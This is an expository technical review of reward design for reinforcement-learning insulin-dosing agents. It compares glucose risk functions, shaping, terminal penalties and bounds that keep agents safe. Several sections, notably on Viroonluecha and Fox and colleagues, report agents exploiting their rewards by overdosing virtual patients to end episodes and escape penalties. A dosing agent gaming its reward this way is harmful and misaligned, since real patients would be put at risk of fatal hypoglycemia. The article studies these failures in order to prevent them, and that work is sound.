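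Magni and colleagues kept Kovatchev's formula but changed the constants "to better suit control performance results". They required readings of 70 and 280 to score 25 each, and a reading of 50 to score the same as one of 400. Fox and colleagues' agent therefore learned from a weighting of low readings against high ones that was originally chosen to compare controllers, without evidence about how much harm each reading does.

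The 2007 paper gives these conditions but not the constants. Fox and colleagues print them as 3.35506, 0.8353 and 3.7932, and state that 70 and 280 both score 25. With those numbers, both score about 22.3. Viroonluecha and colleagues repeat the same constants. The first one seems to contain a stray digit, because 3.5506 satisfies all of the original conditions:

r = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

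The misprint makes little practical difference. It shrinks every score by about 11%, so the penalty for lows relative to highs stays the same, and the balance against a fixed terminal penalty changes only slightly.

In 2008, Magni, Raimondo and colleagues from the same research group made a larger change. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* used the constants 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156 instead. The table compares the three versions.

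| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev | Magni and colleagues, 2007 | Magni and colleagues, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 84.3 | 100.0 |
| 54 | 18.5 | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25.0 | 23.9 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 26.9 |
| 280 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 36.0 |
| Score is zero at | 112.5 | 139 | 126 |

The Kovatchev function penalizes an hour at 70 as much as an hour at 180. The 2007 version of the Magni function penalizes it as much as about seven hours at 180, and the 2008 version as much as about three. The ratio between the penalties at the edges of the target range therefore fell by more than half within a year, in work by largely the same people on the same kind of virtual patient. A designer who takes "the Magni function" from the literature will get quite different penalties for low readings depending on the version.

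None of the three functions penalizes a possibly fatal reading as a catastrophe. Under the Kovatchev function, an hour at 20 mg/dL scores 100, about the same as four and a half hours at 250. Under the 2007 Magni function, the same hour counts as much as twelve hours at 250. This is one reason designers add a terminal penalty, which lets them set separately how much the chance of disaster counts relative to everyday control.

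### Weights from clinicians' rankings

Another way to find an exchange rate is to infer it from clinicians' judgments. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, collected two-week sensor traces from 225 adults who used insulin. They asked 330 clinicians with long experience of such traces to rank them from best to worst, five at a time, with no instructions about what to look for. Each trace received 22 rankings. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the average ranking from the percentage of time in each zone:

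GRI = 3.0 × (below 54) + 2.4 × (54 to 70) + 1.6 × (above 250) + 0.8 × (180 to 250)

In the index, an hour below 54 mg/dL counts as much as 3.75 hours between 180 and 250 mg/dL, or nearly two hours above 250. A score of zero is ideal, and scores are capped at 100. The index correlated closely with the rankings (r = 0.95).

Under these weights, two patients in the study scored almost the same, 76 and 75. The first spent only 31% of the time in range but had no lows, while the second spent 55% in range and 15% below 70. The clinicians also ranked the two traces close together. A reward for time in range alone would favour the second patient by a wide margin. Across all 225 traces, time in range had practically no correlation with time below 70 (r = 0.01), so a policy's time in range may be no guide to its lows.

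The index would be easy to use as a reward. It is a weighted sum of time, so an agent that loses 3.0, 2.4, 1.6 or 0.8 points per reading in the four zones is minimising the index, apart from the cap at 100. Klonoff and colleagues partly had such uses in mind, noting that time in range and time below range do not combine into a well-defined objective for automated optimisation.

But the weights reflect clinicians' opinion, which Klonoff and colleagues call their study's most important limitation. A different group of clinicians might have ranked the traces differently. The review *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* notes that further studies need to establish how well the index predicts long-term complications.

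Another problem with a reward built on the index is that an agent may explore states the clinicians never saw. The patients spent an average of 1.2% of their time below 54, and none spent more than 12%. A half-trained agent can easily exceed that. The clinicians' weight for the very low zone is also only a quarter higher than for the low zone, and a reading of 25 counts the same as one of 53. That may be adequate for summarising two weeks of an outpatient's readings, where 25 is rare, but it only weakly deters an agent that learns by trying doses.

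### The rates in hand-set rewards

Some designers choose the penalty weights directly. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (Lee, Cristello Sarteau and Kosorok, 2026) subtracts 3 points for each hour below 70, 2 for each hour above 250 and 1 for each hour between 180 and 250. These penalties have the same proportions as those in the Glycemia Risk Index, but omit its extra penalty for readings below 54.

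Other rates are harder to see, so the next table applies the exchange-rate formula to two pairs of readings. The first pair, 62 and 215, lies in the middle of the mildly low and mildly high zones. In the second pair, 50 and 300, both readings are more serious. A value of 3 means the agent would accept up to three hours at the high reading to avoid one hour at the low reading. The table leaves out terminal penalties and any reward terms that do not depend on the current glucose reading.

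| Reward or score | 62 against 215 | 50 against 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Magni and colleagues, 2007 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Glycemia Risk Index | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Magni and colleagues, 2008 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Xie, sample code | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Desman and colleagues | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Khamesian and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Kovatchev | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The 2007 Magni function is closest to the clinicians' weights, although its designers did not derive it from clinical rankings. The rates at the bottom of the table are below one, so the agent receives a smaller penalty for an hour at 50 than for an hour at 300.

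Khamesian and colleagues' penalty grows by 7 points per mg/dL below 70 and by 2 points per mg/dL above 180. A reading of 62 is 8 mg/dL below the target range, which adds 56 points, while a reading of 215 is 35 mg/dL above it, which adds 70. They probably did not intend the high reading to add more. A steeper slope protects against lows only if it is steep enough to make up for the narrower range of low readings.

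Zhu and colleagues' function treats low and high readings similarly once the reward for good readings is counted. The penalties start at 0.6 below the range and 0.4 above it, but adding the lost reward of 1 for ideal glucose makes them 1.6 and 1.4. Further out, the difference disappears. A reading of 30 mg/dL, at which a patient could be unconscious, scores −1, the same as a reading of 300. When Zhu and colleagues adapt the agent to an individual patient, a rule separate from the reward also stops the pump's background insulin whenever glucose is below 80.

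### Why a steeper low side raises the level the agent aims for

How heavily the reward penalizes low readings relative to high ones determines what glucose level the agent should aim for, because meals, absorption and sensor errors scatter the results around any target. With exact control over glucose, the relative penalty would hardly matter, because the agent would choose the best reading every time.

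Suppose readings follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on the aimed-for level m, with a standard deviation σ of 40 mg/dL. The reward subtracts w points for a reading below 70 and 1 point for a reading above 180. The average penalty per reading is then

w × P(below 70) + P(above 180)

where P is the probability. Raising m slightly removes some lows and adds some highs. The best m is the point where those two effects cancel, which happens when the height of the bell curve at 180 is w times its height at 70. Solving for m gives

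m = (70 + 180)/2 + σ² × ln w / (180 − 70)

With σ at 40, this comes to 125 + 14.5 × ln w.

| Exchange rate w | Level aimed for (mg/dL) | Below 54 | Below 70 | In range | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 83% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 141 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 80% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 76% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 158 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 69% | 29.5% |

Raising the rate from 1 to 3 removes 4.7 percentage points of lows and adds 8 points of highs, or 1.7 hours of high glucose for each hour of low glucose avoided. Raising it from 3 to 10 adds more than five hours of high glucose for each hour of low glucose avoided. The agent avoids the easiest lows first, so each further hour avoided adds more high glucose than the last. The agent stops when avoiding another hour would add w hours of high glucose.

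Time in range falls with each row of the table, so a designer who tunes the reward to maximize time in range will tend to choose a low exchange rate, even if patients would be safer with a higher one.

The international targets can narrow the choice. In this example, a rate below about 4.6 breaks the limit of 1% of time below 54, and a rate above about 6.9 breaks the limit of 25% of time above 180. These figures are not a recommendation, because real glucose readings do not follow a bell curve. But a designer can use a simulator to train agents at several rates and keep those that meet all the limits.

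A very high rate w is also unsafe. Each doubling of w raises the glucose level the agent aims for by about 10 mg/dL, and at w = 100 that level is 192 mg/dL, which is above the target range. The agent reaches it by withholding insulin, which prevents lows but exposes the patient to the harms of too little insulin.

The size of the shift depends on σ squared, so halving the uncertainty cuts it to a quarter. With a standard deviation of 20 and a rate of 5, the agent would aim for 131 instead of 148. *A closed-loop artificial pancreas based on risk management* describes this caution under uncertainty. A better sensor or an announced meal therefore makes results vary less and also lets the agent aim lower.

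Smooth scores have the same effect. Suppose glucose is equally likely to end up 40 above or 40 below the level the agent aims for. Aiming for about 130 then gives the lowest average Kovatchev score, although the score itself is zero at 112.5. For the 2007 Magni function, the best level to aim for rises from 139 to about 155. An agent trained on that function will keep patients' glucose in the upper half of the target range, because its reward is highest there.

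A controller with a symmetric cost has no such tendency, so its designer has to choose the safety margin by hand. The target for Magni and colleagues' controller was 112 in the main 2007 experiments and 135 in 2008.

### One rate for different patients

The harm from low blood sugar depends on the patient, so a single ratio between the penalties for low and high readings cannot reflect everyone's risk. A healthy adult who feels shaky can drink some juice. A small child may be unable to explain what is wrong, and a frail person living alone may fall and lie there for hours.

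The international panel's limit for frail patients is less than 1% of the time below 70. In the bell-curve example, meeting that limit requires a rate of at least 14 and a target level of 163. That target would be too high for most adults, since it leaves a third of readings above 180. Lee and colleagues applied their penalties of 3, 2 and 1 to records from 25 elderly patients with type 1 diabetes. Not every elderly patient is frail, but at a rate of 3 the patient in the example spends 3.8% of the time below 70, nearly four times the panel's limit for frail patients.

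High readings should count for more during pregnancy, because high glucose can harm the baby within months as well as the mother decades later. If a designer puts the pregnancy range of 63 to 140 into the formula but keeps a rate of 5, the agent aims for 135, just under the upper limit, and 45% of readings are too high. The designer also needs to lower the rate or, better, the patient's glucose needs to vary less.

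The clinicians' weights do not establish how much worse a low reading should count than a high one for children or pregnant women. Klonoff and colleagues warn against applying the index to either group until researchers have validated it for them, and a paediatric review, *Exploring the Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Pediatric Diabetes*, notes that the index's data came from adults.

*Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* later calculated the index for 147 children in Saudi Arabia who rarely had lows. The index had a strong negative correlation with time in range (r = −0.941) and a weak negative correlation with time below 70 (r = −0.244), so children with more lows tended to have slightly better scores. This is probably because they also had fewer highs, which made up most of the total. For a group like this, the index mainly measures high glucose,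 so a designer would need to check the lows separately.

The right rate can also change within a day. A low at 3 a.m. is more dangerous than one at 3 p.m., when the patient is awake to notice it, but the index and all the glucose scores in the tables above give both the same weight.

A designer could train agents with different rates for different patients, or give one agent the rate as an extra input. Fox and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of their 30 virtual patients, ten of them children, but used the same Magni function for all of them. Each policy could adapt to how its patient's body responds to insulin, but not to how much harm a low would do to that patient.

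## Why can a penalty-based reward teach an agent to end the episode?

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when episodes have a fixed length. In a dosing simulation, the length depends on the doses, because a large enough overdose ends the episode by pushing the patient past the simulator's limit. If every step gives a negative reward and ending the episode carries no penalty, an overdose can earn the highest return. Some other additions to the reward cannot create this problem.

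### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often want to give an agent hints, such as a bonus in insulin dosing each time glucose moves back into the target range. But an agent could collect that bonus repeatedly by letting glucose drift out and bringing it back. Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early users of shaping ran into such loops when they rewarded an agent for reaching some area and did not penalize it for leaving.

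Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of hint that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. On each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is the negative of the Kovatchev danger score, which is 22.4 at 250 mg/dL and 7.7 at 180. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 14.7 points when it brings glucose down from 250 to 180 and loses 14.7 when it lets glucose climb back, for a total of zero.

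Over a whole episode, nearly all of these terms cancel, because the agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Here n is the number of steps. The agent's doses don't affect the starting state, so Φ(s₀) cannot favour one policy over another. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero. The hints therefore change how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

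When an episode ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and its value depends on which final state the agent has reached. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for ending in the first state and 100 + 10γ for ending in the second, so it prefers the state with the lower original reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

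The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode, including the state the patient is in when time runs out. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it.

Under this rule, if the potential is minus the danger score and the last reading before the end is 40 mg/dL, the final step gives the agent about 36 points. These points only cancel the shaping penalties the agent accumulated as glucose fell, so they don't reward it for killing the patient. Shaping of this kind gives an agent no reason to end an episode or to avoid ending it. Any such reason has to come from the rest of the reward.

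The theorem also does not cover how well training goes. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave agents a perfect potential, the true value of every square in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose value estimates started at zero soon learned to cross the grid, but those whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

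### Why a constant matters

Suppose the agent receives a reward of −5 on every step and γ is 0.99. A policy that ends the episode after 20 steps has a return of −91, while one that continues the episode for ten days has a return of about −500, so training favors the short episode. Adding 10 to every reward, without changing anything about the patient or the doses, makes the reward +5 per step. The returns become +91 and about +500, and training favors the long episode.

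Over n steps, a constant c adds

c + γc + … + γⁿ⁻¹c = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. This total depends on n. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

Müller and Kudenko connect this result to shaping. Adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), which is −1,000 in the example. But a final state must have a potential of zero for the constant to leave the best policy unchanged, so the designer would have to replace the 10 points on the last step with c/(1 − γ), or 1,000 points, which is the discounted total of receiving 10 points per step forever.

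A terminal penalty can serve simply to offset the per-step penalties an agent avoids by ending the episode early. If a reward includes an unwanted penalty of 5 points per step, a penalty of 500 points on the last step cancels the advantage of ending 100 steps early.

### When an overdose earns more

Fox and colleagues use minus the Magni danger score as the reward, so it is never positive. They point out that an agent could maximise its return by driving glucose to an unsafe level as fast as possible, and they added the penalty of 100,000 for that reason. Viroonluecha and colleagues observed this behaviour when they used minus the Kovatchev score as the reward. The agent learned to inject more insulin, which caused hypoglycemia and stopped the penalties.

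An always-negative reward does not always favor overdosing, because the patient has to pass through heavily penalized readings on the way to the limit. The policies that Fox and colleagues trained from scratch had a median risk of 6.5 per step in testing. With γ at 0.99, continuing at that level forever gives a total discounted penalty of 6.5/(1 − 0.99), or 650 points. To end the episode, the agent has to push glucose below 10 mg/dL. With the constants that Fox and colleagues print, the penalty is 75 points for a reading of 40, 188 for 20 and 359 for 10.

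The table compares the two choices with no terminal penalty. In it, glucose starts at 120 mg/dL and falls by 10 mg/dL every five minutes, which is fast but possible after a large overdose.

| Discount factor | Carrying on at an average risk of 6.5 | Ending the episode at 10 mg/dL | Ending the episode at 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65 | 370 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 650 | 800 | 52 |
| 0.999 | 6,500 | 870 | 53 |

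With Fox and colleagues' discount factor and limit, a typical trained policy does slightly better by continuing the episode than by overdosing the patient to end it. Overdosing becomes the better choice once the average risk exceeds 8, and the upper quartile in their tests was 9.3. If a half-trained agent leaves the patient at 250 mg/dL, it loses about 1,570 points by continuing but only about 770 by overdosing. The incentive to overdose is therefore strongest early in training, before the agent has found anything better. The incentive is weaker when glucose falls more slowly. If glucose drops by only 5 mg/dL per step, the agent loses about 1,300 points by ending the episode from 120 mg/dL.

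The penalty also depends on whether the reward uses the true glucose or the sensor reading. Fox and colleagues write their reward as a function of the sensor reading, and their sensor never reads below 40. If the program calculates the reward that way, the penalty for a low reading never exceeds 75 points, however far the true glucose falls. The overdose then loses about 410 points in total and scores better than a typical trained policy.

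A larger discount factor makes ending the episode more attractive because the agent gives more weight to the future penalties it would avoid. At a discount factor of 0.999, even excellent control earns a lower return than the overdose that ends the episode. This is awkward for drug dosing, where designers choose a large discount factor so that the agent takes a dose's delayed effects into account.

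The glucose limit that ends the episode has the greatest effect. If the episode ends at 70 mg/dL, the agent never has to pass through the lower readings, which carry larger penalties. With γ at 0.99, ending the episode gives a higher return than continuing once the average risk exceeds about 0.5, and even a patient held steady at 120 mg/dL has an average risk of 1.0. With a reward like this one, a strict limit meant for safety gives the agent an easy way to avoid further penalties.

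Rewards that give points for good readings are less likely to teach an agent to end the episode, but they can still do so. Xie's sample reward, for example, has no terminal penalty, and according to Basu and colleagues, the simulator originally ended episodes when glucose fell below 70 or rose above 350. An agent that keeps a patient in range 40% of the time, at +1 per reading, and high for the other 60%, at −1, averages −0.2 points per step, or a discounted total of −20 over the long run at a γ of 0.99. It would score higher by overdosing, because it would collect a point for every reading on the way down through the target range, then lose only 2 points for the reading that ends the episode.

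### An hour of treatment, 95% of it in range

Viroonluecha and colleagues began with a set of small tests on one child, one adolescent and one adult. They ended episodes when glucose fell below 70 or rose above 350, to keep the patient away from dangerous levels. Otherwise an episode could last up to 10,000 three-minute steps, or 500 hours. They compared two rewards:

- one point for every step with glucose between 70 and 350
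- minus the Kovatchev score, with a terminal penalty.

They trained agents for a million steps with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. The table gives the average episode length in minutes for agents that received only the latest glucose reading.

| Patient | PPO, one point per step | PPO, risk score | SAC, one point per step | SAC, risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 234 | 43 | 39 | 36 |
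| Adolescent | 618 | 59 | 124 | 54 |
| Adult | 556 | 64 | 88 | 59 |

With PPO, the risk score cut episodes to about an hour or less, despite the terminal penalty in the reward. Episode lengths also barely varied. For the adult, the 95% confidence interval was less than a minute either side of the average, compared with more than two and a half hours when the reward was one point per step. One would expect such regular endings from an agent that gives a large dose straight away and waits for it to work.

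The penalty was probably too small to deter the agent from ending the episode. Viroonluecha and colleagues do not report its size in these tests, but they set γ to 0.999, so a steady loss of 1 point per step adds up to 1,000. Under the Kovatchev function, the agent loses 2.9 points per step even when it holds a patient at 150 mg/dL, well inside the target range. It would therefore lose about 2,900 points by continuing, but only a few dozen, before the penalty, by letting glucose fall to 70 and ending the episode. If the penalty was 100, as in their other reward, it would have made almost no difference.

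The percentage of time in range is misleading for these agents because it ignores how long each episode lasted. For the adult, the PPO agent trained on the risk score kept glucose in range 95% of the time, against 42% for the agent trained on a reward of one point per step. But the first agent's episode lasted only 64 minutes, or about 21 readings, and ended at its single out-of-range reading, which was below 70. That agent kept the patient in range for about one hour and the other for nearly four, out of a possible 500.

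The same distortion can affect comparisons between trained agents and ordinary treatment. In later tests, Viroonluecha and colleagues simulated a standard regime of background insulin plus mealtime doses. The glucose results for children looked reasonable, but those runs covered on average only 78% of the planned ten days because some virtual children reached a glucose level that ended the run. An evaluation can avoid this distortion by reporting how many episodes finish or by counting the missing time as time out of range.

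None of these results changed much when the agents received the last hour of readings instead of only the latest one, or when their networks had built-in memory. The tests covered only three patients, and the two rewards differ in more than their sign. Still, the gap under PPO appeared in all three patients and was several times larger than the uncertainty.

### When the incentive is not the cause

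The SAC columns show that an agent can also end episodes early when the reward gives it no reason to. The agent earns one point per step, so it always loses points by ending early, yet SAC's episodes lasted only 39 to 124 minutes. Viroonluecha and colleagues observed that SAC injected insulin aggressively and quickly drove patients' glucose too low, whereas most PPO episodes ended because glucose was too high.

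The poor learning has been attributed to a combination of features. Insulin acts after a delay, and the agent has no advance information about meals. With glucose limits at 70 and 350, a high dose soon ends the episode, and a low dose lets the next meal end it, so the agent gets little experience of good control. Sensor noise also makes the terminal penalty seem random, because the simulator applies it according to true glucose while the agent receives a noisy reading. However, removing the noise did not help.

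In Basu and colleagues' experiment, the agent that overdosed received only current glucose as input, and its reward should have discouraged overdosing. Ending the episode subtracted 100 points, and one good reading made up for about ten bad ones. They also tested a hand-written rule that gives 5 units at 190 to 200 mg/dL, 1 unit less for every 10 mg/dL below that, and nothing at 150. The rule does not learn from rewards, but all ten of its test episodes still ended with low glucose.

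A short episode does not by itself show that an agent is exploiting its reward. To check, the designer can run a simple, safe controller in the same simulator and calculate its return with the same reward function. If the agent that ends episodes early has the higher return, the reward is at fault. If the safe controller does, the agent has failed to learn behaviour that the reward already favours, and the designer should examine the state, the limits or the training.

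Viroonluecha and colleagues changed several of these at once. Their final design gives 1 point for each step between 70 and 180 and nothing outside that range, except for −100 below 10 or above 1,000, where the episode now ends. The agent also makes decisions less often, so it can see more of a dose's effect before choosing the next one. Only PPO with a memory learned good policies in this setting. It completed all its ten-day test runs, 20 for each of 30 patients, with about 73% of the time in range. The researchers call the longer gap between decisions the key change, so the result gives little evidence of how much the new reward contributed.

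### Ways to remove the incentive

A terminal penalty is the most direct remedy. It has to exceed the penalties the agent would avoid by ending the episode, which are at most the discounted sum of the penalties it would receive by continuing. For a policy with an average risk of 6.5 per step and a γ of 0.99, a terminal penalty of 650 is enough, so Fox and colleagues' 100,000 is far more than enough. They found the penalty crucial when training agents from scratch.

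Viroonluecha and colleagues object that the penalty is one more setting to tune, and that the right value depends on the expected episode length. They argue that because the goal is never to reach the limit, the penalty should be infinite, or at least large enough to outweigh the rest of the patient's life. An agent that discounts future rewards doesn't need a penalty that large. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, fifty more years of treatment at a risk of 6.5 per step add up to only 650 points. But they are right that the penalty needs tuning. The penalty required grows tenfold when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999, so raising γ without raising the penalty can bring the problem back. The necessary penalty also depends on how badly the agent controls glucose, which changes throughout training.

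When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained agent to a new patient, they replaced the terminal penalty with a *positive offset*, adding 100 to every reward. With their danger score, the reward for a step is then positive when glucose is between about 33 and 620 mg/dL, so an agent that ends the episode gives up future reward. Over a long episode, with a discount factor of 0.99, the offset adds up to 100/(1 − 0.99), or 10,000. It therefore has the same effect on which policy is best as a terminal penalty of about 10,000, a tenth of the one it replaced.

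The two remedies affect training differently. A terminal penalty is rare and very large, while an offset changes the reward at every step by the same small amount. Fox and colleagues report that returns became more consistent without the penalty, which gave the algorithm a steadier signal. They considered the penalty's extra protection unnecessary because their initial policies were already stable.

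Müller and Kudenko show that an offset also changes how an agent explores. If value estimates start near zero and every reward is negative, each dose the agent tries soon looks worse than the untried ones, so it tries them all, including the large ones. If every reward is positive, the first doses it tries look better than the rest, and it tends to repeat them. That may be useful when fine-tuning a good policy, but an agent that starts from scratch could get stuck on the first doses it tried.

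A *survival reward* gives points for each step in an acceptable state and never goes below zero while the episode lasts, so the agent cannot gain by ending the episode early, whatever the discount factor. But the reward may not distinguish good treatment from merely survivable treatment. In Viroonluecha and colleagues' first tests, a glucose reading of 340 earned the same point as a reading of 120, and the PPO agents left patients above the target range 44% to 57% of the time. Narrowing the rewarded range to 70 to 180 fixes this for insulin. Rewards for hospital patients can have a similar flaw and favour keeping someone stable over making them better.

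The default reward in Xie's simulator is instead the risk at the previous step minus the current risk, so the agent gains when glucose becomes safer and loses when it becomes more dangerous. Without discounting, the sum over an episode equals the first risk minus the last. An agent could therefore let glucose swing between 40 and 400 for ten days, finish at 112, and earn as much as one that kept it steady throughout.

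With discounting, the readings in between do count, and so does the way the episode ends. Apart from the starting risk, the return then equals

−(1 − γ) × (risk₁ + γ risk₂ + γ² risk₃ + …)

with the last risk repeated forever. An agent that ends the episode does not escape the charges but fixes them at their final level. On the Kovatchev scale, an end at 10 mg/dL fixes the charge at 193, which is far worse than any reasonable alternative. An end at 70 fixes it at 7.8, about the same as a steady 180, so an agent that controls glucose poorly would still gain by ending there. This reward needs no terminal penalty to prevent deliberate overdosing, but only if the limits are extreme.

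Kwon and colleagues tie the terminal penalty to the time left. In their diabetes simulator, an episode ends early when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600, and the agent loses

2 × (number of steps remaining)

Each training episode lasts one day and has 288 decisions, one every five minutes. The penalty for ending an episode early is proportional to the time left, so an agent loses about 576 points if it ends the episode at the very start and 288 if it ends it halfway through. Outside medicine, PDE Control Gym's *Pre-implemented Rewards*, the documentation of a benchmark for controlling physical systems, describes a reward that also multiplies a penalty by the time left.

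The factor of 2 fits the rest of Kwon and colleagues' reward well. The main term compares the predicted risk after the agent's recommendation with the predicted risk if it recommends nothing, so an agent that recommends nothing scores zero. The largest penalty for doing nothing is 0.005 points for each mg/dL above 180, which comes to 2.1 at the upper limit of 600. In almost any state, an agent would lose more by ending the episode than by doing nothing for the rest of the day. Kwon and colleagues also add a survival bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 points for in-range steps on which the agent recommends nothing.

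A penalty scaled this way adjusts automatically to the episode's length, which addresses part of Viroonluecha and colleagues' objection. But the designer still has to choose the factor, and the penalty shrinks as the day goes on. The penalty for a fatal low is 24 points an hour before the end and 2 points with one step left. Kwon and colleagues' agent also receives the time of day, so if every episode starts at the same hour, it could learn to take greater risks in the evening, even though a death is equally serious at any hour.

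## How large must a terminal penalty be?

At the median risk of Fox and colleagues' policies, a penalty of 650 points cancels the advantage of ending an episode only if the agent receives it immediately. Insulin works over hours, so a dose at noon can make a fatal low certain by 12:30, though the patient's blood glucose may not reach 10 mg/dL until 3:00. The agent discounts a penalty that far ahead, so the designer has to make it larger to compensate.

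### States that no dose can rescue

Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the patient is at 150 mg/dL with five units still to act, those units would lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, and a pump that delivers only insulin cannot prevent the fall.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state like this irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet a failure but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car so close to a pedestrian that it will hit them even if the driver brakes at once. The other non-failure states make up what control theorists call the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one course of action avoids failure forever.

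With an insulin pump, most unrecoverable states involve low glucose, because the agent can add insulin but not remove it. Which states are unrecoverable also depends on the simulator. Many that are unrecoverable for Fox and colleagues' virtual patients would be recoverable if those patients could eat when their glucose falls.

Once a patient is in an unrecoverable state, every dose leads to the same end, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one dose to another. The penalty has to deter the earlier dose that put the patient there. If failure comes H steps after that dose, the agent discounts the penalty to γ^H of its size when choosing the dose. With five-minute steps and γ at 0.99, a penalty four hours away is discounted to 62% of its size. With γ at 0.9, the value Zhu and colleagues used, it is discounted to 0.6%.

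*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) describes a way to find unrecoverable states without this dilution. The method learns a separate set of values with γ = 1, so a bad outcome counts in full however late it comes. In a dead-end state, the best achievable value is exactly −1.

### A penalty that outweighs everything else

Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty large enough to make every unsafe action score worse than every safe one. They assume that an agent in an unrecoverable state reaches failure within H steps, whatever it does. After failure, the agent receives −C on every step forever. The ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max.

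The argument compares the best case for an unsafe dose with the worst case for a safe one. At best, the unsafe dose earns the maximum reward for H steps and then the penalty:

r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − Cγ^H/(1 − γ)

At worst, the safe dose earns the minimum reward for ever, which comes to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe dose wins even in this comparison if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Most dosing simulators end the episode at failure and apply one penalty. To match a reward of −C on every step from failure onward, that penalty must have magnitude C/(1 − γ), the discounted total. With γ = 0.99 this is 100C, so a terminal penalty of C would be 100 times too small.

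The required size depends heavily on the ordinary reward. If the reward is 1 in range and 0 outside it, γ is 0.99, and failure comes 48 steps after the overdose, then C must exceed 1/0.617 − 1, or 0.62, and the single penalty must exceed 62. The final design of Viroonluecha and colleagues uses this kind of reward, with a penalty of 100. If the ordinary reward is instead a danger score that reaches the hundreds, the penalty must be far larger.

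### Checking the 100,000

Fox and colleagues use minus the Magni score as the reward, so r_max is 0, at a glucose of about 139 mg/dL. The worst reward before the episode ends comes at the lower limit of 10 mg/dL. With the corrected constant of 3.5506, the score there is

10 × (3.5506 × ((ln 10)^0.8353 − 3.7932))² ≈ 402

The upper limit of 1,000 mg/dL scores only about 191, so the lower limit sets r_min, which is −402. C must therefore exceed 402/γ^H, and if γ is 0.99, the single penalty must exceed 40,200/γ^H.

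A penalty of 100,000 meets this condition as long as γ^H is above 0.402, which holds for delays of up to 90 steps, or seven and a half hours. Rapid-acting insulin lasts three to five hours, and *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also simulates insulin dosing, counts a dose as active for four hours. A fatal overdose should cause death within that time. For a five-hour delay, the penalty must exceed about 73,500, so the 100,000 used by Fox and colleagues is large enough. They chose γ by experiment, in combination with the penalty, and do not mention a bound of this kind.

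The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The program computes the reward from the patient's true glucose. If it uses the sensor reading, which never falls below 40, the worst score is about 84 and the penalty is large enough for delays of up to about 20 and a half hours.
- The constant is 3.5506. With the misprinted 3.35506, the worst score is 359 and the limit is 101 steps, or nearly eight and a half hours.
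- A dose has a certain result, and at least one available dose is completely safe.
- The safe alternative could be as bad as a glucose of 10 mg/dL for ever.

The last assumption makes the bound very cautious, because nobody could live at 10 mg/dL. If the safe alternative has the median risk of 6.5 per step, the penalty needs to exceed only 650/γ^H, or about 1,050 points for a four-hour delay. The cautious bound is still useful early in training, because it holds however badly the agent controls glucose.

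A penalty below the bound can still deter an overdose. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* uses ten-minute steps, the same γ and a penalty of 10,000. Its reward ranges from 51 at ideal glucose to about −123 at the lower limit of 10 mg/dL. The bound is therefore 12,300 with no delay and about 17,000 with a four-hour delay. But even with the four-hour delay, the overdose would be the better choice only if the safe alternative averaged worse than −68 per step. Within the simulator's limits of 10 and 600 mg/dL, only glucose readings below about 18 mg/dL give a reward that low.

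### How the delay and the discount factor interact

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. If an agent that leaves the viability kernel always fails within some fixed time T, then some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. Any larger penalty also works and leaves the best policy inside the kernel unchanged. This is because a sufficiently penalised agent never visits the failure states, so the exact size of the penalty doesn't affect its return.

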